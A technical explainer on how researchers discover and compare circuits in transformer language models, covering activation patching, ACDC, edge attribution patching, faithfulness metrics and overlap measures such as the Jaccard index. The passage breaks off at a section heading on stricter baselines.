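# Comparing circuits found under different tasks or corruptions in neural networks

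## What circuits are and what it means for two of them to be similar

A circuit is a small part of a neural network's computation that accounts for one behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name or making a verb agree with its subject. Circuits are central to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms a person can follow. Researchers have extracted circuits for a growing number of narrow tasks, and some have compared circuits for different tasks, or circuits for the same task found with differently worded prompts. They use these comparisons to conclude that a model reuses components across tasks, that it has separate components for separate tasks, or that a mechanism stays the same when the inputs change. Whether these conclusions are justified depends a good deal on how the researchers found the circuits and what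 they mean by "similar".

### A transformer as a graph

In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) treat the network as a directed graph G = (V, E), where the nodes V perform computations and the edges E carry results from one node to the next. They define a circuit as a subgraph C = (V_C, E_C), with V_C ⊆ V and E_C ⊆ E, that performs one coherent piece of computation.

Researchers choose what counts as a node. In transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, a node is usually a component, meaning either an attention head or a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block. An attention head moves information from one token (a word or a fragment of one) to another, while an MLP block transforms the information at each token separately. Much of the circuit literature is based on GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 that is tiny by present standards. It has 12 layers,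 each with 12 heads and one MLP block, for a total of 156 components.

The graph's edges follow from how these components communicate. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the "residual stream", a vector at each token position that every component reads from and adds its output to. At any depth, the stream equals the original token embedding plus the outputs of all earlier components. A head in layer 2 can therefore feed a head in layer 9 directly, so the graph needs an edge from each component to every later one.

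In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. This total is exactly right if each head's queries, keys and values are treated as separate inputs. The queries and keys together determine where the head looks, and the values determine what it copies. Counted this way, 31,320 edges run into heads, 1,014 into MLP blocks and 157 into the output. A circuit that keeps one or two per cent of them, the size Hanna and colleagues aimed for, still has about 325 to 650 edges.

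### A running example

The best-known circuit performs a task called indirect object identification, or IOI. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a competent model should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small does this. They scored the model by its logit difference, which in this example is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A logit is the raw score a model gives a candidate next token before converting scores into probabilities. Across 100,000 sentences they generated from 15 templates, the average difference was 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

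The circuit has 26 attention heads in seven classes, three of which form its main path. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" occurs twice. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) pass this information to the name mover heads, which therefore attend less to "John" and copy the remaining name to the output.

To find out which components matter, researchers pair the clean prompt with a corrupted one that lacks the information the task depends on. Hanna and colleagues change the second "John" to a third name, giving "When Mary and John went to the store, Sally gave a drink to". The sentence is still grammatical and has names in the same places, but it no longer favours either of the first two names, so the model assigns them about equal probability.

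### Activation patching

Most discovery methods build on activation patching, an experiment with three runs. The researcher first runs the model on the clean prompt and stores every activation, that is, every vector the components produce. Next comes a run on the corrupted prompt, again with everything stored. In the third run the model receives the clean prompt once more, but at one chosen component the researcher overwrites the activation with its value from the corrupted run and lets the rest of the computation proceed from there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the effect as

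effect of a component = M(clean run) − M(patched run),

where M is the task's score, here the logit difference. If patching one head takes the logit difference from 3.56 down to, say, 1.5, that head was carrying something the model needed in order to choose between the two names. If the score stays put, the head does not matter for this particular contrast, though it may well matter for others (and, as will appear, a backup may have stepped in).

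The swap can go in either direction. Putting a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether one component is enough to restore the behaviour, while putting a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether the model needs that component. To test a single edge, researchers overwrite only what component A sends to component B. This is called path patching. Wang and colleagues used it to trace the IOI circuit backwards from the output. Patching the direct path from heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 to the output (the numbers give layer and head, counting from zero) caused a large drop in the logit difference. Patching 10.7 and 11.10 caused a large rise, because those two heads write against the correct answer. Both still belong to the circuit, so discovery methods usually rank parts by the size of their effect and ignore its sign.

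Patching is one form of ablation, the general term for replacing an activation to remove what it contributes. The simplest form, zero ablation, sets the activation to zero. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy, and they point out that zero is an arbitrary value because later components may rely on the average activation as a kind of constant offset. They instead used mean ablation, which replaces a component's activation with its average over a reference set of prompts. This removes only the information that varies across the set. If a head's output amounts to "a name, and the name is John", the average keeps "a name" but loses "John". The choice of reference set therefore matters. In every IOI sentence one name occurs twice, and an average over IOI sentences would preserve that information, so Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names.

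Resample ablation replaces an activation with the one from a single corrupted prompt. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) prefer this method in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. The argument for it is that zeros and averages can push a model into internal states that no real text produces. Hanna and colleagues also patch with corrupted prompts, but consider mean ablation a reasonable alternative that would probably give similar results. The choice of ablation method can affect which circuit researchers find.

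### From single effects to a whole circuit

Wang and colleagues assembled their circuit by hand. Conmy and colleagues automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). ACDC starts from the full graph G and works from the output back towards the input. At each node it tries to remove the incoming edges one after another, each time overwriting the edge with its corrupted value and comparing the output with that of the full model. The comparison uses KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, which is zero when the two are identical. Writing H for the graph that remains at that point, ACDC deletes an edge e for good if

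KL(G ‖ H without e) − KL(G ‖ H) < τ,

where τ is a threshold the researcher sets; a higher τ gives a smaller circuit. On the Greater-Than task, in which "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" calls for a number above 17, ACDC kept 68 of roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, and earlier manual work had found all 68. The price is a separate forward pass for every edge. There is also a catch that matters for comparisons. ACDC judges each edge against whatever graph is left, so its result can depend on the order of the visits, and Conmy and colleagues report one case in which it did. Where two parallel routes do the same job, the algorithm may delete whichever it meets first and then has to keep the other.

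Edge attribution patching, or EAP, avoids the long sequence of trials by estimating every edge's effect at once. For an edge from component u to component v, with clean activation z and corrupted activation z′, the estimate is

score(u→v) = (z′ − z) · ∇L,

where L is the loss (the task score with its sign reversed) and ∇L is its gradient with respect to the input of v on the clean prompt. In words, the score is the distance the activation would move under patching, times the rate at which the loss changes as v's input begins to move. Two forward passes and one backward pass yield the scores for the whole graph. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) describes the remaining step, which is to sort the edges by absolute score and keep the top k. Unlike ACDC, EAP scores each edge as though all the others were intact. It also breaks down where the gradient is zero.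 That rules out KL divergence as the loss, because on the clean prompt the unpatched model has zero divergence from itself, the lowest value possible, and at a minimum the slope is flat.

EAP with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG, is the remedy Hanna and colleagues proposed. It computes the gradient at several points on the straight line between the corrupted and the clean input (between their embeddings, since one cannot blend words) and averages the results:

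score(u→v) = (z′ − z) · (1/m) Σ ∇L at x′ + (k/m)(x − x′), for k = 1, …, m,

with x and x′ the clean and corrupted embeddings. A made-up case shows the difference. Suppose the loss is zero as long as some activation is above 1, and grows by one unit for every unit below that. The activation is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, so patching it really raises the loss by 1. At the clean value the slope is zero, and EAP gives the edge a score of zero. With five steps, and an activation that moves evenly with the input, EAP-IG looks at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The slope is −1 at two of those points and zero at the other three, which averages to −0.4, and multiplying by the movement of −2 gives 0.8. Five steps is also what Hanna and colleagues chose in practice. Across six tasks on GPT-2 small, their EAP-IG circuits matched or beat EAP circuits in faithfulness.

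### Faithfulness

Faithfulness is the extent to which the model's behaviour survives when the researcher ablates everything outside the circuit. Since scores on different tasks have different ranges, Hanna and colleagues normalise it:

faithfulness = (circuit's score − corrupted score) / (full model's score − corrupted score).

Here the circuit and the full model both receive the clean prompt, and the corrupted score is the full model's score on the corrupted prompt. A value of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model, and 0 means it does no better than a model without the relevant information. The IOI circuit has a logit difference of 3.10, compared with 3.56 for the full model. If the corrupted score is zero, the circuit's faithfulness is 3.10 / 3.56, or 0.87, matching the 87% that Wang and colleagues report. If the model still had a logit difference of 0.40 in favour of the right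 name on the corrupted prompt, the circuit's faithfulness would be 2.70 / 3.16, or 0.85.

The adjustment can be much larger when the corrupted prompt points to the opposite answer. With a full score of 4, a corrupted score of −4 and a circuit score of 2, faithfulness is 6 / 8 = 0.75, although the circuit reaches only half the model's score. The measure can also fall outside the range 0 to 1. Barez and colleagues note that a circuit can outscore the full model or do worse than the corrupted run, and that the ratio is hard to interpret when the denominator is close to zero.

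A more basic difficulty is that many circuits may be faithful to the same behaviour. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model that contains two identical circuits side by side and gives the right answer if either works. Each circuit is perfectly faithful on its own, but they share no components. GPT-2 small is also redundant, though less so. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because eight backup heads took over. A "naïve" version of the circuit, which keeps only 13 of the 26 heads and leaves out the backup heads and the heads that write against the answer, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, closer than the 26-head circuit did. So two faithful circuits can differ by 13 heads even when the model, task, wording and corruption are the same.

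### What a comparison may claim

Researchers draw three kinds of conclusion from comparing circuits. They may conclude that two circuits are shared, meaning that the model handles both conditions with the same mechanism or a substantial part of it. They may instead conclude that the circuits are distinct, meaning that the model handles each condition differently. The third conclusion is that a single circuit is robust, meaning that it still accounts for the behaviour when some condition changes.

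Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) review examples of each kind in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) found consistent circuits for subject–verb agreement in English and Spanish in the model Gemma 2B, which supports sharing. Franco and colleagues (2026) traced circuits for individual IOI prompts and found that different templates produce systematically different circuits, so circuits seem to be distinct even within a single task. The review's evidence on robustness is less encouraging, since uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed that the IOI circuit can fail systematically on some harmless-looking inputs.

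"Robust" is also the most ambiguous of these words. It may mean that repeating the discovery under the new condition finds the same parts, or that the old circuit remains faithful on the new inputs. Given the redundancy in GPT-2 small, a repeated search could easily find different parts even though the old circuit still works. Claims that two circuits are distinct have the same problem, since a search among interchangeable routes would also produce different parts.

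### Three levels of similarity

It helps to separate the levels at which two circuits can be similar. Bayat Makou and colleagues arrange these levels as a triangle of structure, function and representation.

A circuit's structure is the set of components and edges that the discovery method selected. Structure is the easiest level to examine, since comparing it requires only two lists of edges and a measure of their overlap, and many comparisons have relied on it. A circuit's function is what it does when it runs. The natural way to compare function is to run each circuit on the other's inputs and see whether the task score holds up.

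Two circuits can have the same parts and outputs but differ in representation, meaning what their activations encode. In the IOI circuit, the duplicate token heads and induction heads (which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to what followed it) could in principle pass on either the name "John" or the position where "John" first appeared. Wang and colleagues tested this by patching in activations from other sentences. Activations from sentences with altered position information caused at least 88% of the drop that came from patching the S-inhibition heads themselves, while activations from sentences with different names in the same positions caused less than 8%. These heads therefore mostly pass on a position. A circuit for another task might use the same heads to pass on a name, and a list of edges would not show the difference. Franco and colleagues found something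 similar within IOI, where a name mover head can carry quite different internal signals from one template to another while its overall role stays the same.

Bayat Makou and colleagues count two circuits as genuinely specialised only if they have low similarity on all three levels. They call it "phantom specialization" when the parts differ but each circuit works on the other's inputs and the activations are interchangeable. They found this in circuits for a copying task, extracted from five models using rarer and more common words. Circuits can also share many parts but differ in how well they reproduce the model's behaviour. In experiments by Hanna and colleagues, EAP and EAP-IG circuits both had high node overlap with reference circuits found through direct interventions, but the EAP circuits were clearly less faithful on several tasks.

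## Making two circuits comparable

Before comparing two circuits, researchers must decide how to obtain each circuit's list of parts. The choices with the largest effect are the unit of analysis, how token positions are treated, circuit size, how examples are combined, and the discovery method. If two circuits differ in one of these as well as in their task, they may overlap little for reasons unrelated to the task.

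### Units

If two circuits share an attention head or an MLP block, both tasks depend on something that component writes, but it may not be the same thing. Sharing an edge is a stricter condition, because the same component must matter in both tasks through what the same second component reads from it. Two circuits can consist of the same heads and still share few edges.

Researchers can also compare circuits made of units smaller than whole components. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks from five language models of up to 4 billion parameters, once with whole components as units and once with individual MLP neurons. A neuron here is one number in the hidden layer of an MLP block. Each model has 234 to 1,188 components and 229,376 to 350,208 neurons.

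For one model, Gemma 2 2B, Li and Subramani also used features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a separate network trained to rebuild an activation from a few directions in a very large learned set. Many researchers interpret each direction, or feature, as one concept. Under that interpretation, two circuits that share a feature share a concept. But the features depend on the SAE as well as the model, and the SAE rebuilds the activation only approximately. In Gemma 2 2B, the SAEs left between 6% and 53% of the variance unexplained, depending on the layer.

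Two circuits are more likely to share coarse units because each unit can perform several functions. Li and Subramani point to superposition, the tendency of networks to represent more features than they have dimensions. If an addition task and a science quiz use different features of the same MLP block, both circuits include the block even though they have no features in common.

Two circuits made of coarse units can also overlap simply because the model has few such units. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks and 208 attention heads, so a circuit made of the top 10% has 24 components. With EAP-IG, the average circuit for a single IOI prompt contains about 22 MLP blocks and two heads, and so does the average circuit for a multiple-choice task about the colours of objects. Two sets of 22 blocks out of 26 must share at least 18, so the Jaccard index of two such circuits (the number of shared components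 divided by the number found in either) is at least 18/30, or 0.6, whatever the tasks are.

Neuron circuits separate tasks more clearly than component circuits do, but they hardly repeat from one example to the next. In Li and Subramani's EAP-IG circuits, the neurons that recur in at least half of a task's examples make up a median of 3.9% of any one example's circuit, compared with 88.6% for components.

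The unit also determines how many edges a percentage represents. GPT-2 small's graph has 32,491 edges, or 11,611 if each head's queries, keys and values count as a single input, so "one per cent of the edges" can mean 325 or 116. Bayat Makou and colleagues treat the three inputs as one, and their graph for Pythia-160m, which has the same number of layers and heads, has 11,467 edges. This is slightly fewer than for GPT-2 small because attention and MLP blocks in the same Pythia layer read the same input and cannot feed each other.

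Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, propose a measure of size that works across units:

|C| = Σ |N_u ∩ N_C| / |N_u|, summed over all edges (u, v) in C,

where N_u is the set of neurons in component u and N_C the set of neurons in the circuit. ("Neuron" in this formula means one dimension of any hidden vector, inside an MLP block or not.) Including a whole component counts as including all its outgoing edges, and including one of its neurons counts as the corresponding fraction of them. By this count, a single head in the first layer of GPT-2 small costs 409 edges, or 1.3% of the graph. Circuits made of whole components did poorly in MIB, and Mueller and colleagues think this cost is the likely reason.

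### Token positions

Most automatic methods give each edge one score for the whole prompt, so the edge is in the circuit at every token or at none. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this can go wrong. An edge that scores 100 at one token and −100 at another has a total score of zero, so it ranks below an edge that scores 1 and 3. Even when no signs conflict, an edge that scores 2 at one token and 0 at the other ranks below an edge that scores 1.5 at both, although the first edge has the larger peak effect.

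Haklay and colleagues measured how often this happens by ranking the edges of GPT-2 small on IOI under different rules for combining positions. Letting opposite signs cancel replaced 17.1% of the top 1% of edges. Summing over positions instead of taking the largest score replaced 17.5%. Changing only the sample of prompts replaced just under 4%.

Their own method, position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), scores every edge separately at every position. It also adds edges that run through an attention head from one position to another. To score one of these, PEAP recomputes the head's output with a single key, value or query swapped for its corrupted version, and then uses the gradient as EAP does:

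score = (z*_h − z_h) · ∇M,

where z_h is the head's clean output, z*_h the recomputed one, and ∇M the gradient of the task score with respect to that output. On the Greater-Than task, PEAP circuits reached similar faithfulness to circuits with merged positions while using orders of magnitude fewer edges.

Keeping positions apart is harder when prompts vary in length, because the fifth token may be a name in one prompt and a verb in another. Haklay and colleagues handle this with a schema, which divides each prompt into labelled spans. "War" and "Black Plague" can then both fill the span "subject", although one is longer. Haklay and colleagues add up the scores within each span and average over prompts. The choice of schema affects the result. For Greater-Than, a schema that put all four digits of the starting year into one span produced less faithful small circuits than a schema that split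 the year in the middle.

A schema also requires the same spans in the same order in every prompt, which seriously limits comparisons. Two IOI templates that introduce the names in opposite orders do not fit one schema, and two unrelated tasks may share no position except the last token. Keeping positions separate therefore suits comparisons between prompts with the same sentence pattern, such as prompts with rare words and prompts with common ones. Researchers who compare different tasks will usually have to merge positions, but they can at least avoid the cancellation by summing the absolute values of the scores.

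### Size

Researchers usually either give both circuits the same number of edges or grow each one until it reaches the same faithfulness. Using the same number of edges makes overlap figures easier to interpret, while matching faithfulness ensures that both circuits account for their tasks equally well. Either method can produce a misleading result. As a hypothetical example, suppose X, Y and Z are groups of ten edges each, ranked in that order in any task that uses more than one of them. One researcher always takes the top 20 edges, and another takes the smallest top-ranked set that reaches a faithfulness of 0.9.

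| What the two tasks use | Jaccard index at 20 edges each | Jaccard index at 0.9 faithfulness each |
|---|---|---|
| Both use X and nothing else | 0.33 | 1 |
| One uses X and Y; the other needs X, Y and Z | 1 | 0.67 |
| Both use X and Y, but X alone gives one of them 0.9 | 1 | 0.5 |
| One uses X and Y, the other X and Z; X alone gives each 0.9 | 0.33 | 1 |

When both tasks use only the ten edges in X, fixing the circuit size at 20 edges fills the other ten places with edges whose scores are close to zero. If those edges differ between the tasks, the circuits appear to differ. When one task also needs Z, the same limit excludes Z and the circuits appear identical. Fixing faithfulness instead makes the circuits appear to differ if the tasks rely on the same edges to different degrees. It also hides a real difference if the edges that distinguish the tasks contribute only the last tenth of the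 performance.

Computing both figures does not distinguish tasks that use only X from tasks that diverge after X, because both cases give 0.33 and 1. A curve of faithfulness against size would distinguish them, since going from 10 edges to 20 improves faithfulness only for the tasks that diverge after X.

Researchers who use ACDC often fix the threshold τ instead. Bayat Makou and colleagues chose τ on a mixed sample of words and applied it to every frequency band, so it wasn't tuned to any one band, but circuit sizes could still vary. In Pythia-410m, the circuits averaged 3,976 edges for the rarest words in the main comparison and 3,296 for the most common. Two circuits of these sizes would have a Jaccard index of only 0.83 even if the larger contained all of the smaller. Circuit size also depends strongly on τ. Moving it one step on their grid changed a circuit of 3,444 edges into one of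 5,949 or 2,073, depending on the direction.

Mueller and colleagues avoid picking a size by measuring faithfulness f at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. One of their two scores, the integrated circuit-model distance, is

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk,

where C_k is the circuit that contains a share k of the edges. Zero is the best possible value. The other score, the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR), is the area under f itself. It rewards methods for finding parts that help the task, while CMD rewards them for matching the full model, including the parts that hurt.

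These scores are useful for ranking methods, but they give little weight to circuits of the size that most comparisons use. Half of the integral covers circuits with more than 50% of the edges. A method whose circuits had zero faithfulness up to 1% of the edges and perfect faithfulness from 2% onwards would get a CMD of about 0.015, better than most scores in MIB.

### Combining examples

Most methods average each edge's score over all examples and keep the top edges. Li and Subramani instead find a circuit C_i for each of n examples, taking the top K% of units, and keep the units that appear in a large enough share P of these circuits:

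S_P = { c : (1/n) Σ 1[c ∈ C_i] ≥ P }.

The term 1[c ∈ C_i] is 1 if unit c is in the circuit for example i, and 0 otherwise.

Averaging scores across prompts and taking a consensus of the per-prompt circuits can pick different parts. Suppose there are ten prompts and each prompt's circuit has room for one head. Head A scores 20 on one prompt and 0 on the rest, while head B scores 1 on all ten. Averaging picks head A, whose mean score is 2 against 1, but a consensus rule picks head B, which is in nine of the ten circuits. Averaging is the natural choice for finding the parts with the largest total effect, while a consensus rule is better for finding the parts the model uses regularly.

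Averaging can also cancel out edge scores of opposite sign. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes work by Nikankin and colleagues, who saw some EAP-IG edge scores change sign between samples of the same task. They resampled the training data many times and dropped the edges whose sign was unstable. Combined with two other changes to the selection step, this gave strong CMD scores on most tasks. On multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1 8B, however, the score was 0.45, far worse than the 0.14 of ordinary EAP-IG.

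Consensus can also favour the wording of the prompts over the task. In Gemma 2 2B, 256 SAE features were in at least half of the IOI circuits, but ablating all of them left the model's accuracy at 100%. When Li and Subramani instead ablated each prompt's own top features, the log-probability of the correct name fell by 12 to 20 nats, making it at least 160,000 times less likely. They conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, and that the features that determine the name differ from prompt to prompt. Comparing consensus circuits in this case would therefore have meant comparing templates.

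The settings K and P also change the size and make-up of a circuit. For circuits with K of at least 5%, raising P from 50% to 100% shrank EAP-IG component circuits by a factor of about 3, while raising it only from 50% to 75% shrank neuron circuits by a factor of 5 to 10. In Llama 3.2 3B, heads made up 18% of the addition circuit at K = 5% and 86% at K = 30%, largely because the model has only 28 MLP blocks, so larger circuits must consist mostly of heads.

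The number of examples actually used to find each circuit also needs checking. Bayat Makou and colleagues specified 256 per circuit, but the software used only one batch, so discovery on their largest model used 64. The number was the same for every condition within a model, so their comparisons between frequency bands were still balanced.

### Discovery method

Li and Subramani ran their experiments with EAP-IG and again with relevance patching (RelP). Both methods multiply a change in activation by a gradient, but RelP alters the rules for the backward pass. For example, it treats attention patterns and normalisation factors as constants so that scores pass between layers in a more orderly way. For RelP, Li and Subramani took the gradient only on the corrupted prompt, rather than along the path that EAP-IG uses.

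The circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23 for components and 0.16 for neurons. The circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had a Jaccard index of 0.56 for components, so changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did.

The task may still matter a good deal, because much of the 0.56 comes from MLP blocks that EAP-IG selects for nearly everything, and RelP finds less overlap between tasks. But the two methods disagree about much more than a few borderline components, since the rank correlation between their component scores averaged only 0.36. For IOI in Gemma 2 2B, MLP blocks made up 95% of the EAP-IG circuit and 19% of the RelP circuit, so EAP-IG suggests that the task depends mostly on MLP blocks and RelP suggests that it depends mostly on attention.

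ACDC and EAP-IG also disagree. On the copying task, with equal numbers of edges, Bayat Makou and colleagues found Jaccard indices from 0.60 in the smallest model to 0.28 in the largest. Replacing EAP-IG with plain EAP gave almost the same range, 0.59 to 0.25. Some of the overlap in the smallest model is expected by chance, because ACDC kept around 30% of all edges there, and two random selections of that size would have an index of about 0.18.

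The lower overlap values are weak evidence that the model has two equally good mechanisms, because they partly come from comparing a circuit that works with one that does not. At these sizes, the EAP-IG circuits retained only 2–15% of the full model's accuracy in the four larger models, while the ACDC circuits retained 79–99%. One possible reason is that ranking edges one by one can select a set that does not connect into a working path.

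MIB shows that faithfulness alone is not enough to determine which method has found the right edges. On IOI in GPT-2 small, patching every edge directly had a CMD of 0.02, and EAP, EAP-IG and a method that learns which edges to mask all had 0.03. Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known IOI circuit and tested how well each method ranked its edges. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen edge in the circuit scores higher than a randomly chosen edge outside it. Guessing gives 0.5. EAP-IG scored 0.71, and a variant that interpolates between activations instead of inputs scored 0.81. Direct patching scored only 0.28, perhaps because it needs so much compute that they ran it on fewer examples.

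One response is to combine methods. Arad and colleagues report that Mondorf and colleagues averaged the edge scores of three EAP variants and a pruning method. On IOI in GPT-2 small, this raised CPR to 2.43, from 1.85 for EAP-IG, but CMD stayed at 0.03. Averaging selected edges that contribute more to the right answer, but it did not bring the circuits closer to the full model.

When comparing circuits across tasks or inputs, it is safer to find both circuits with one method and then repeat the comparison with another. Li and Subramani found the same main contrast between components and neurons with both of their methods. Bayat Makou and colleagues likewise found that circuits had no consistent advantage on their own frequency band under ACDC, EAP or EAP-IG, even though the methods chose largely different edges.

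### Settings to report

A published comparison should state these settings for both circuits:

- The unit, the total number of units or edges in the graph, and whether queries, keys and values count separately. For SAE features, also the SAE and what happens to the part of the activation it fails to rebuild.
- Whether positions are merged or separate, with the rule for adding up scores or the schema.
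- The corrupted prompts, the ablation value and the direction of patching.
- The task score, and whether edges rank by signed or absolute effect.
- The discovery method and its settings, such as ACDC's threshold or the number of steps in EAP-IG.
- The rule for choosing the size, and the size and faithfulness of each circuit that results, preferably at several sizes. Faithfulness figures should come with the level of evaluation, since keeping every outgoing edge of a selected component can raise them a great deal.
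- The number of examples that discovery actually used, the way of combining them, and K and P where they apply.
- The number of times the researchers repeated the discovery under each condition.

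## Measuring the overlap of parts and of scores

Researchers can measure how similar two circuits are once they have found both under the same settings. They can count the parts that the circuits share or compare the scores that the discovery method gave to every part in the graph. The formulas below are for edges, but they also apply to components, neurons or features.

### Two circuits

Consider a graph of 1,000 edges in which circuit A has 50 edges, circuit B has 100, and 40 edges belong to both. The most common measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, which in symbols is

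J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

Together, the two circuits have 50 + 100 − 40 = 110 distinct edges, so J is 40/110, or about 0.36. An index of 0 means the circuits share no edges, and 1 means they have the same edges.

Intermediate values of the Jaccard index J can make the overlap between circuits look smaller than it is. If two circuits have the same size, each shares a fraction 2J/(1 + J) of its edges with the other, so an index of 0.5 means that they share two thirds of their edges. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports mean indices of 0.30 to 0.66 between circuits for different variants of one task, where each circuit consists of the top 5% of edges. The paper describes this as "at most a moderate fraction" of the edges, but an index of 0.66 means that about 80% of each circuit's edges are shared.

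The Jaccard index also hides differences in size. A and B have an index of 0.36, and so do two circuits of 75 edges each that share 40. But A lies mostly inside B, while the two 75-edge circuits each share just over half their edges. When the sizes differ, the index cannot reach 1. Its maximum is the smaller size divided by the larger, which for A and B is 50/100, or 0.50.

Intersection over minimum divides by the size of the smaller circuit instead:

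IoMin(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / min(|A|, |B|).

For A and B this is 40/50, or 0.80. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, used it alongside the Jaccard index to compare the weights a network needs for different tasks, and described it as a measure of "subsetness". Like the Jaccard index, it ranges from 0 to 1, but it equals 1 whenever the smaller circuit lies entirely inside the larger one, including the useless case where the larger circuit is the whole graph.

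Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, computed both measures for ten string-editing operations in a small transformer, with individual activations as units. Most pairs of circuits had a Jaccard index between 0.20 and 0.30. The circuits for reversing a string, swapping its first and last items, and moving the first item to the end reached 0.36 to 0.42, with an IoMin of around 0.60. Mondorf and colleagues also conclude that the copying circuit, the smallest of the ten, is largely embedded in the others. Some of this overlap is due to the size of the other circuits. The circuit for "prepend", which puts the second of two strings first, keeps 39% of the model's activations, so it would contain on average 39% of a random set of activations.

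Directed containment gives one figure for each direction. The share of A that lies in B is |A ∩ B| / |A|, or 0.80, and the share of B that lies in A is |A ∩ B| / |B|, or 0.40. The higher of the two is always the IoMin. Bayat Makou and colleagues added this measure to their study of word frequency because the Jaccard index is symmetric, and they found that the circuits for rarer words contain more of the edges used for common words than the other way round. But this asymmetry reflects only the circuits' sizes. The number of shared edges is the same in both directions, so 0.80 is twice 0.40 because B is twice as large as A. The useful figure is the share of the smaller circuit that lies in the larger, compared with the share expected by chance.

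### More than two circuits

With m circuits C_1 to C_m, researchers can count the conditions in which each edge occurs:

n(e) = Σ 1[e ∈ C_i], for i = 1, …, m.

The count runs from 0 to m. Bayat Makou and colleagues used five word-frequency bands and called edges with a count of five the "universal core" and edges with a count of one "band-specific".

These counts can distinguish cases that have the same pairwise indices. Suppose three circuits have 100 edges each and every pair shares 40, giving a Jaccard index of 0.25. The shared edges may be the same for every pair, so that all three circuits have a core of 40 edges in common. Or each pair may share a separate set of 40, so that no edge occurs in all three.

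The counts have weaknesses too. An edge that narrowly misses the cut-off in one condition drops out of the core, and adding a condition can shrink the core but never enlarge it. Random selection also produces many edges with a count of one. If five circuits each took 100 of the 1,000 edges at random, about 328 edges would occur in exactly one circuit, and most likely none would occur in all five. A large number of condition-specific edges is therefore weak evidence of specialisation.

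When there are many circuits to compare, overlap can be measured by how often each edge appears in them. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports these frequencies for 330 circuits found in GPT-2 small under varying discovery settings. Only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit. Of these, 231 were in at least 10% of the circuits, 94 in at least 30%, and 7 in more than 80%. Those frequencies imply an average circuit of at least 45 edges, and 330 random circuits of that size would have covered about 12,000 edges. The circuits found were therefore concentrated in the same small set of edges, although very few of those edges were in nearly all the circuits.

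### Overlap by chance

Suppose two circuits each hold a fraction p of a graph's N edges, chosen at random and independently. Any given edge is in both with probability p², so the circuits share about p²N edges. Their sizes add up to 2pN, which counts the shared edges twice, so the union has about 2pN − p²N edges. Dividing one by the other gives

J by chance ≈ p²N / (2pN − p²N) = p / (2 − p).

Two random circuits have an expected index of about 0.005 if each holds 1% of the edges, 0.05 if each holds 10%, and 0.33 if each holds 50%. If the circuits hold different fractions p and q, the formula becomes pq / (p + q − pq). Circuit A holds 5% of the graph's 1,000 edges and circuit B holds 10%. By chance they would share 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 5 edges, and their index would be 5/145, or about 0.03.

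| Measure | Value for A and B | By chance | Highest possible at these sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index | 0.36 | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| Intersection over minimum | 0.80 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Share of A that lies in B | 0.80 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Share of B that lies in A | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

Hanna and colleagues tested their overlaps for significance with the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement. In the notation used here, the probability that two random circuits share exactly k edges is

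P(k) = C(|B|, k) · C(N − |B|, |A| − k) / C(N, |A|),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Adding up P(k) from the observed overlap upwards gives the p-value. This is a low bar. For circuits the size of A and B, 11 shared edges are enough for p < 0.01, and the Jaccard index is then only 0.08.

Dividing the index by its chance level gives large ratios that are hard to compare. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which presents a method of further training that makes a behaviour's circuit more concentrated, reports this ratio for circuits from runs with different random seeds. For IOI, the median Jaccard index was 0.53, or 205 times the chance level. For a task on code documentation, the index was higher, at 0.76, but only 45 times the chance level. The ratio cannot exceed (2 − p)/p, which is 199 for circuits with 1% of the edges and 19 for circuits with 10%, so it largely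 reflects how small the circuits are. A better measure is the index's distance above chance as a fraction of the distance from chance to its ceiling. For A and B, this is (0.36 − 0.03) / (0.50 − 0.03), or about 0.7.

### Stricter baselines

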